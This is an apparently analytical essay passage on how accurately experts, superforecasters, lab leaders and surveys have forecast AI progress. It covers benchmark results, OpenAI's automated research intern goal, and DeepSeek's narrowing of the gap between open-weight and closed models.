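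Insiders seem to have more often known about a rival technology but undervalued it. The large meat companies Swift and Armour discounted boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. Managers at Xerox knew that other companies were making small copiers, but apparently did not grasp how much Canon's toner would reduce the cost and trouble of servicing them. Such insiders have the relevant facts but draw the wrong conclusion, so a forecaster can still learn a lot from them. It helps to ask what a rival's product can do now, how fast it is improving and what would have to change for it to succeed, rather than whether it is a threat. When an insider cites a failed attempt, it also helps to ask whether the obstacle is still there. A lab researcher who says that a method doesn't work may have tried it three years ago on a much smaller model.

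Some misjudgments concern only what customers will do with a technology. *Disruptive innovation, managerial cognition, and technology competition outcomes* (Vecchiato, 2016) compares Motorola and Nokia in the 1990s. Motorola had long sold two-way radios and pagers to people at work, and it promptly adopted the new mobile technology. It saw the phone as a productivity tool and made its models as small and light as it could. Nokia thought people wanted to stay in touch with friends and family, so it offered larger keypads for text messages and covers in different colours, and became the new leader. Motorola's engineers would have been excellent sources on how light a phone could be by 1996 but poor ones on why teenagers would want it. A capability forecast needs only the first kind of knowledge. The 900,000 figure was also a forecast of demand, so it is better evidence about predicting the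 use of AI than about predicting what models will be able to do.

Outsiders who expect incumbents to overlook rivals can also be wrong. Christensen and Joseph Bower argued that disk drive makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch format, just as their predecessors had ignored earlier small drives, and that new competitors would displace them. One of the drive makers, Conner Peripherals, had a marketing executive named Gary Marks who disputed this in public. In their reply, the two theorists accused him of the very error that their argument described. The larger formats dominated the industry, and manufacturers eventually stopped making 1.8-inch drives.

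## Whose forecasts from 2022 to 2026 came true

Christensen and Bower had an influential theory about incumbents, but the incumbent's marketing executive was right about 1.8-inch drives. Supporters of the fourth view would have looked for a measured trend and extended it instead of choosing between the theorists and the executive, because they think a date forecast this way deserves the same weight whether it comes from a student or a chief executive.

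Research on older technologies gives this view some support. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had a shorter time horizon. They were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so the results don't support adding a few years to every prediction.

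Methods that relied on asking experts still produced the most forecasts of things that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. A forecaster could therefore ask a lab employee what is possible and estimate the date from a trend, if someone already measures that capability.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in a 1967 book about the year 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. The same two people made all hundred forecasts, so differences between forecasters cannot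 explain the gap. Albright asks whether steady drivers such as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing more predictable than other fields. That is plausible but unproven. If the fields were equal in size, 80% is about nine forecasts out of eleven, and three different verdicts would have cut it to just over half. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were unusually accurate, but could not explain why from their data.

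### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Four of them concerned AI systems' test results. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

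| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Dividing the probability the experts gave each outcome by the probability the superforecasters gave it yields a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be very strong evidence only if the outcomes were independent. All four reflect the fact that language models generally improved faster than expected, so together they may not be much stronger evidence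 than a single question.

The experts' confidence in progress made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes, 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, 32 times the actual amount.

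The two groups were almost equally accurate across the resolved questions. The experts were more accurate than the other group on AI and less accurate on hydrogen, but nothing about the experts themselves would have let someone predict this in 2022.

Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Of all the results, this one most favours the fourth view. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The comparison pools all the subjects, so it does not mean that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad gold.

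Forecasters were already underestimating progress on AI benchmarks before 2022. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that they did so in an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. The same forecasters overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

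### Enthusiasts predict 2025

The publication AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter, so a selection effect was almost certain. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

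| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

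On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code a model is given and 1 is a human expert's score. The result comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested, so the forecast may have been less accurate than it looks.

Four of the five forecasts were fairly close, and two were almost exact, which is a good record for a group that expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups' forecasts for the next year were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

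The figures in brackets illustrate how much trend-followers depend on the labs. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, but AI Digest didn't update the survey's reference numbers until several weeks after releasing the survey. Because of one company's model, a respondent who started from 2% was extending a different trend from one who started from 24%.

The forecasts for Cybench missed by the most, 20 percentage points. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave, and thinks two mistakes explain the miss. Some respondents said that the benchmark looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected labs not to report improvements, because a high score on a hacking test suggests that a model could be dangerous, which invites scrutiny. In fact, a score of 82% became public within the year.

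These respondents discounted insiders because of secrecy rather than hype, and doing so made their forecasts worse. Their account of the incentive was reasonable, but they overestimated its strength, which is easy to do because people can see which way a motive pushes without knowing how strongly. There are too few written explanations to tell how much of the 20 points came from this mistake.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Epoch AI thinks respondents missed this mainly because they underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training. The last question,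 about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

A company's own ratings are a poor way to settle a capability forecast. The company chooses the tests, decides what counts as high and can drop a category. Questions like these also assume that OpenAI will reach the threshold first. If a Chinese developer or an open-weight model had done so, every question would still have depended on OpenAI's ratings to resolve.

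The respondents were much less accurate about revenue. Although they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

### LEAP, a panel with lab employees on it

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger panel every month since June 2025. This Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, produced the time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 described earlier. When the institute presented its first results, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry respondents, or about 6% of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia.

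The industry group did not stand out as expecting faster progress than the other expert groups. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concludes that it found no evidence that people's field explains their disagreements, and says this casts doubt on the common belief that AI company employees are the optimists.

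The test was not well suited to detecting a bias among lab insiders, because 56 of the 76 industry respondents worked elsewhere. Even if all 20 employees of the five companies had expected faster progress than every one of the other 56, about a third of those 56 would still have exceeded the industry group's median. A more realistic bias would have moved the median much less, and groups of around 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences reliably. Comparing the 20 directly with everyone else would be more informative, though 20 people is also a very small sample.

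LEAP's early forecasts of capabilities have mostly been too low. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. According to a comment on the post, the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model by only two.

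The panel was also too cautious about FrontierMath. In 2025, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would have essentially mastered it by the end of 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, though this measures adoption rather than capability.

### Which trend to follow

The time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 show why "follow the trend" is incomplete advice. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. If it doubled every seven months, the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured for the 50% horizon, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December:

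1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4

The median expert predicted exactly what the older trend implies, though panellists may have used quite different reasoning. A doubling every four months, the more recent pace, gives about 6.4 hours. METR's result for Mythos came close to the median prediction before the survey closed.

Over a slightly longer period, experts expected progress to fall behind even the older seven-month trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, which gives September 2027 on the seven-month trend and February 2027 on the four-month trend. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. The superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, were now closer to both trends.

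According to the fourth view, it doesn't matter who makes a forecast once the data are available. This view is less helpful when the data fit two trend lines. Someone then has to judge whether a faster pace is a new trend or a blip, and a lab employee may have better grounds for that judgment than someone watching public scores.

Mathematics was harder to forecast because no existing trend pointed clearly to the result. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or below, and another quarter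 put it at 81% or above. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem.

The researchers' median answer was about 28 years later than that, even though the selection effect should have made people who chose a career in AI favour early dates. If the new proofs came from a change of method, extrapolating from the old benchmark scores would not have revealed it.

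### Six months that could mean eighteen

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest comparison of who was right. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025, reviewed the previous 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin. Someone who expected whatever those leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate.

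Todd has a stake in his finding that chief executives were nearly right, because readers accused him of repeating their hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he reports his own errors, and in most of them he underestimated AI progress. In LEAP he predicted a best score on FrontierMath of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and he puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by December 2027, partly because he thought that solving exercises with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas.

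Todd explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect a score of 10% to reach only 12% in that time. Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, and his prediction of a six-hour 80% horizon by the end of 2026 is close to the 6.4 hours that the four-month trend gives.

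By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw this progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

This table lists dated statements that can be used to check Todd's rule about lab leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the first four to contrast with its panel. The last two come from the plans Altman announced for OpenAI in October 2025.

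| Who and when | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI will "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | Systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Not yet, with a year left |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
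| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Open until 2035 |
| Altman, October 2025 | Systems may "make small new discoveries" in 2026, with big ones possible in 2028 | Big ones came in 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

Musk called the outcome "increasingly likely", which is slightly softer than the version in the table. But the outcome did not happen by the end of 2025, and the models Hong tested in November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

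Altman expected major discoveries about two years later than they came, even though he was a chief executive with access to unreleased models and strong commercial reasons to sound bold. He hedged both dates, so he was not badly wrong, but a forecaster who had moved Altman's dates later to correct for optimism would have been less accurate than one who had left them unchanged.

The four predictions about human-level AI also range from the end of 2025 to 2035, and individual leaders' own forecasts vary. In the same month that Amodei said 2026 or 2027, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that models would "gradually get better than us at almost everything" over the next two or three years, which allows for early 2028. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) quotes that remark, along with Hassabis saying in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Hassabis'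 estimate had gone from as soon as ten years in autumn 2024 to three to five years that January, and was back up to five to ten by August.

Critics suspect that forecasters keep pushing such dates back. In 2023, Amodei said on Patel's podcast that something much like AGI could be two or three years away, and in early 2025 he was still saying two or three years. If a forecast moves back a month every month, it shows that the speaker thinks AI is important but gives listeners almost no information about when such a system will arrive.

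### How far the rule stretches

Todd's rule works for six-month forecasts, but people can extend it to longer ones by allowing either a delay of up to a year or a total wait of up to three times the one stated. On the first reading, Musk's prediction should come true by the end of 2026 and Amodei's by the end of 2028. On the second, Musk has until the end of 2027 and Amodei until some point between 2031 and 2034. A rule that generous could hardly fail this decade, so lab leaders' good record over the past 18 months is weak evidence about their predictions of human-level AI.

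The most detailed test of a long prediction comes from two contributors to *AI 2027*, who graded their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measured quantity with its pace in the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on pace. They put the overall figure at about 0.65, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised it to about 0.75. At those rates, six months of events in the scenario took eight or nine months in reality. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%, a range that includes the updated figure but not the original one.

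The summary figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 0.58 and 0.66 by grouping related predictions first. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they consider that a worse indicator. They graded themselves, and they emphasised the less flattering method. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further unless automated research compensates.

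AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on famous predictions. By August it had settled five of the twelve forecasts it tracked, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from lab leaders: Musk's, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only hit was a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had bet on it against Paul Christiano. Even that hit is less clear than it looks, because someone can bet on an outcome without thinking it likely.

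Twenty per cent is a poor score, but the site deliberately tracks the loudest predictions, and it uses AI models to check its verdicts. Its grading can also test something other than the original prediction. The site marked Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the fourth miss, as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it does not show whether AI reads scans better than they do.

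Altman's prediction about agents is similarly hard to judge, because "join the workforce" has no agreed test. OpenAI's own records suggest that the change came late. Its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but was working with them every day by mid-August. OpenAI also reports that the total running time of agents in its research organisation stayed below total human working time until June 2026. By the summer, agents were evidently part of the workforce at this one unusually keen employer. That was more than half a year after the predicted date, but the prediction still counts as a success under Todd's rule.

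Amodei's forecast of the share of code AI would write is just as hard to check. Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic makes Claude, so its share is a poor guide to the share elsewhere.

### OpenAI grades its own roadmap

OpenAI's plan to automate its research looks like a much better prediction to score because it came with two dates. On October 28, 2025, the company said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information singled out this "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman was more guarded, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his warning that "we may totally fail at this goal".

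The dates were clearer than the goal. Altman wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, but he gave no test for recognising one. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he wanted to build an automated researcher and define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". This is sensible, since people have argued about the meaning of AGI for years, but it lets the company define the goal it has to meet.

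On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Fortune (2026) also noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics.

The supporting evidence is mixed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer than those. Human interns also need help, and the definition includes the words "under human direction", so on a generous reading OpenAI met its goal. Someone who expected to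 hand over a three-day project and collect the results would probably disagree.

The 2028 goal is further away than the word "researcher" suggests. Fortune describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI says it is making strong progress.

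The first milestone is modest evidence in insiders' favour. OpenAI named a target month eleven months in advance and had something to present when it arrived. But the target was part of OpenAI's own roadmap, and the company could move staff and computing power to meet it. Its success is therefore better evidence about what OpenAI will build than about what the whole field will do, and it doesn't show whether another developer had an equally good research assistant sooner.

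### The missing comparison

These studies compare experts with superforecasters, industry staff with economists, and executives with everyone else. None compares forecasters who relied on lab insiders with those who didn't, and no other study seems to have done so. That distinction matters because the group a forecaster belongs to doesn't determine their sources. A superforecaster may build an estimate around a lab's roadmap, while a lab employee may look only at public benchmarks.

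Todd is one forecaster who took insiders seriously. He began a March 2025 article with the growing confidence of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and asked whether it was just hype. He then examined four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and giving models more time to think, and estimated whether each could continue until 2028. His later forecasts in LEAP were higher than most panellists' and closer to the outcomes. But he had used trends as well as executives' views, so we can't tell from his record how much each contributed to his accuracy. Where he missed badly, he still predicted slower progress than occurred.

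Researchers could run a better test using the explanations that LEAP's panellists gave for their forecasts, which total 1.7 million words in the first three surveys alone. They could mark every explanation that cites a lab leader, a roadmap or a conversation with an employee, and compare the accuracy of those forecasts with the rest as the questions resolve. They would have to account for the likelihood that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to quote executives. To detect origin errors, they would also need new questions about who will make an advance, because the resolved questions mostly don't cover this.

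## DeepSeek and the gap between open-weight and closed models

DeepSeek's rise is nearly a test of people's beliefs about who would make the next advance. In 2023 and 2024, several executives and officials publicly estimated how far Chinese AI developers trailed American ones. DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, then released two open-weight models that anyone could test against those estimates.

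### "A couple of years ahead of China"

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a defence conference that America was "a couple of years ahead of China" and could not let it catch up. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reports that she was asking Congress for money to enforce limits on chip exports. The following April, Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that China's technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the leaders (Le, 2024). In May, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, put the American lead at "two or three years probably" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, 2024).

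Tsai had no obvious reason to flatter American companies, which made his estimate more credible. But he led one of China's largest developers, and the model that proved him wrong came from a much smaller one. His estimate was also repeated with more certainty than he had given it. Tsai had said "possibly", but in a July commentary in Fortune (2024), the writer described leaving a Shanghai AI conference in agreement with him that China was "at least two years behind". The writer had seen some poor products there, including an app that drew a baby with fuchsia skin, but a trade show is a bad place to judge a country's best models.

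Critics often add a remark by Sam Altman to this list, but it is a weaker example because he was talking about small teams rather than China. In 2023 an investor asked him how an Indian start-up could build a foundation model. According to Zee News, he answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us", but that start-ups should try anyway. In February 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he told an audience in India that people had taken the comment out of context. Storyboard18 reports that he still thought staying at the frontier of pretraining was expensive.

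Schmidt changed his mind about China's AI progress before DeepSeek became famous. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying that a meeting had convinced him China was two to two and a half years behind, but that he had since concluded from new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that he was wrong. On November 18, 2024, he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, as Mao and Patel reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (2024). He used public releases to correct what he had learned in a private meeting, but he overcorrected. In six months he went from saying the United States led by two or three years to saying China led, and the best measurements of the period support neither claim.

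A two-year lag can be checked against release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of its reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. If Chinese developers were two years behind, they would match it around September 2026.

### V3, R1 and the $6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a short chunk of text), so it needs far less computing power than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

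On benchmarks of the time, V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave V3 a composite score of 94.1 and GPT-4o a score of 95.5. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, but said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding.

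R1 followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek had first trained R1-Zero, which reasoned well but mixed languages and produced text that was hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers then trained a model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. Next they trained it on selected good answers, including ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless. Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated o1, with similar results. R1 arrived 130 days after o1-preview, about 20 months sooner than a two-year lag implied.

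The reported cost of training V3 attracted almost as much attention as its performance. heise online's *DeepSeek* explains the calculation. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of just under 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.8 million × $2 = $5.6 million

The $5.6 million covers one training run. DeepSeek states in its own report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that much of the public missed this caveat. The company also had to obtain its chips. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of training one American model, which Amodei put at a few tens of millions of dollars for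 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many people instead compared it with the billions that American labs spend in total.

He argued that V3 was on trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was weaker than the best American models by a factor of about two in training cost. Together, these guesses imply that a model like V3 would normally cost about an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier, and V3's saving was no larger than that. Outsiders had other reasons to be impressed. On the day of V3's release, the programmer and blogger Willison calculated that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which looked weaker than V3.

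Amodei was writing after the event, when it is easy to call a result expected, and he was a competitor who campaigned for export controls. He wrote that DeepSeek differed from earlier cases because a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost. If he was right about the trend, someone who extended it would have predicted the right date but probably the wrong country, which makes DeepSeek an unusually clear case of origin error.

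Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1's release, presumably because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei called the fall baffling, since labs tend to spend any savings on training better models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, enthusiasm for AI investment soon recovered. The timing was also odd, because the $5.6 million figure was for V3 and had been public for a month. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it let users read its reasoning, which o1 did not.

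### Public but unread

V3 surprised some employees of American labs, but others were paying attention. Amodei says Anthropic took notice of V3 when it came out, and The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, called it "excellent". Neither reaction shows that anyone at Anthropic or Meta had expected V3.

Much of the evidence had been available for months. Angelo Calvello, in an opinion piece for *Institutional Investor*, counts more than ten DeepSeek papers before the one on R1. In mid-2024 a Bloomberg columnist wrote that its coding model had impressed much of the technology world, and a scientist at an American start-up told the *Financial Times* that its unusual design matched leading models at lower cost. V2 already contained V3's two main design ideas, including its version of mixture-of-experts. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates V2 to May 2024,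 the month Schmidt said America led by two or three years.

Most of the evidence against the claim that China was two years behind was public but unread. DeepSeek did keep some facts private, but nobody needed them to doubt that claim. Amodei says DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the model's final performance was private for a few weeks at most. Outsiders still don't know exactly how many chips the company had.

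In hindsight, DeepSeek looks easier to spot than it was. Calvello also quotes a blog that called DeepSeek a "game-changer" in mid-2024, but almost every start-up gets similar praise from someone. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had to pick DeepSeek out from Alibaba, Tencent and many smaller Chinese developers. It would have been easier to test the best Chinese models every few months, whoever made them, and compare their scores with those of older American models.

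Calvello blames the surprise over DeepSeek on the assumptions that America's lead was insurmountable, that nobody could compete without billions of dollars, and that export controls would hold China back. Sinica Podcast, a programme about China, adds that Western media have very few reporters there, and that a stereotype of Chinese people as copycats keeps Westerners from seeing their originality. American lab employees read the same newspapers as everyone else, so their jobs give them little advantage on this subject and may encourage closed ignorance.

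### The argument over who was wrong

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses the forum's community of confidently underestimating China and then failing to admit it. It quotes Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety start-up, as saying on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". It also quotes someone who wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing to build AGI.

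Leahy replied that his remark had been true when he made it two years earlier, and that only American companies were then driving the race. He compared the criticism to mocking someone in 2008 for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a reasonable defence of a statement about the present. But listeners were deciding whether a slowdown in the West would work, which depended on what China would do over the following years, and nothing in the remark suggested that it might soon be out of date.

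Other replies argued that the post had mixed up different predictions. Several of the people it quoted had doubted that China's government was racing to build AGI, and a good chatbot from a hedge fund is weak evidence about a government's intentions. One of those quoted, who had said only that a report offered no evidence of such a race, added that V3 and R1 had not advanced the absolute frontier. Another commenter thought everybody had expected China to follow quickly behind America, which seems too generous given how many people had put the gap at two years.

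The most useful reply came from a commenter who had roughly expected some unknown Chinese lab to do something great. The commenter wondered whether good forecasters avoid such vague claims. A forecaster could have made the claim specific by writing in early 2024 that there was a 30% chance that a company they had never heard of would release the best open-weight model within a year.

The post collects embarrassing quotations, so it cannot show how common the mistake was. Its author also went too far the other way, insisting that Chinese developers were already winning by some measures. Still, most of the people quoted did not work for frontier labs. Forecasters made this mistake without help from insiders, and a Chinese executive made it too.

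### How to measure the lag

The length of the open-weight lag depends heavily on which score people use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine learning tasks, and finds that the same model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. In Cloutier and colleagues' composite, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to catch up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

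The measured gap also depends on whether the calculation looks backward or forward. Looking back from an open-weight model's release gives a definite answer, because the closed model already exists. People often care more about how soon anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one, but nobody can answer that until it happens. The backward-looking average leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet. On WeirdML, for instance, R1 arrived four months after o1-preview but didn't match it, and 11 months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had.

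The most careful comparison, from 2026, covered 17 benchmarks. Its researchers set a series of score thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart. They started a clock when a closed model first crossed a threshold and stopped it when an open-weight model did. This gave about 110 measurements:

| Benchmarks | Current lag |
|---|---|
| 9 with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| 8 with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

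On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. For Chinese open-weight models alone, the researchers found nearly the same lag back to July 2024, but a notably longer one before then. The people who estimated a two-year lag in late 2023 or the spring of 2024 may therefore have been closer to the truth than DeepSeek's later success suggests. If China was two years behind in April 2024 and seven to ten months behind that December, its developers covered about two years of American progress in eight months. Probably some of that apparent gain was real and some came from an error in the original estimate.

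### Private tests, public tests and copying

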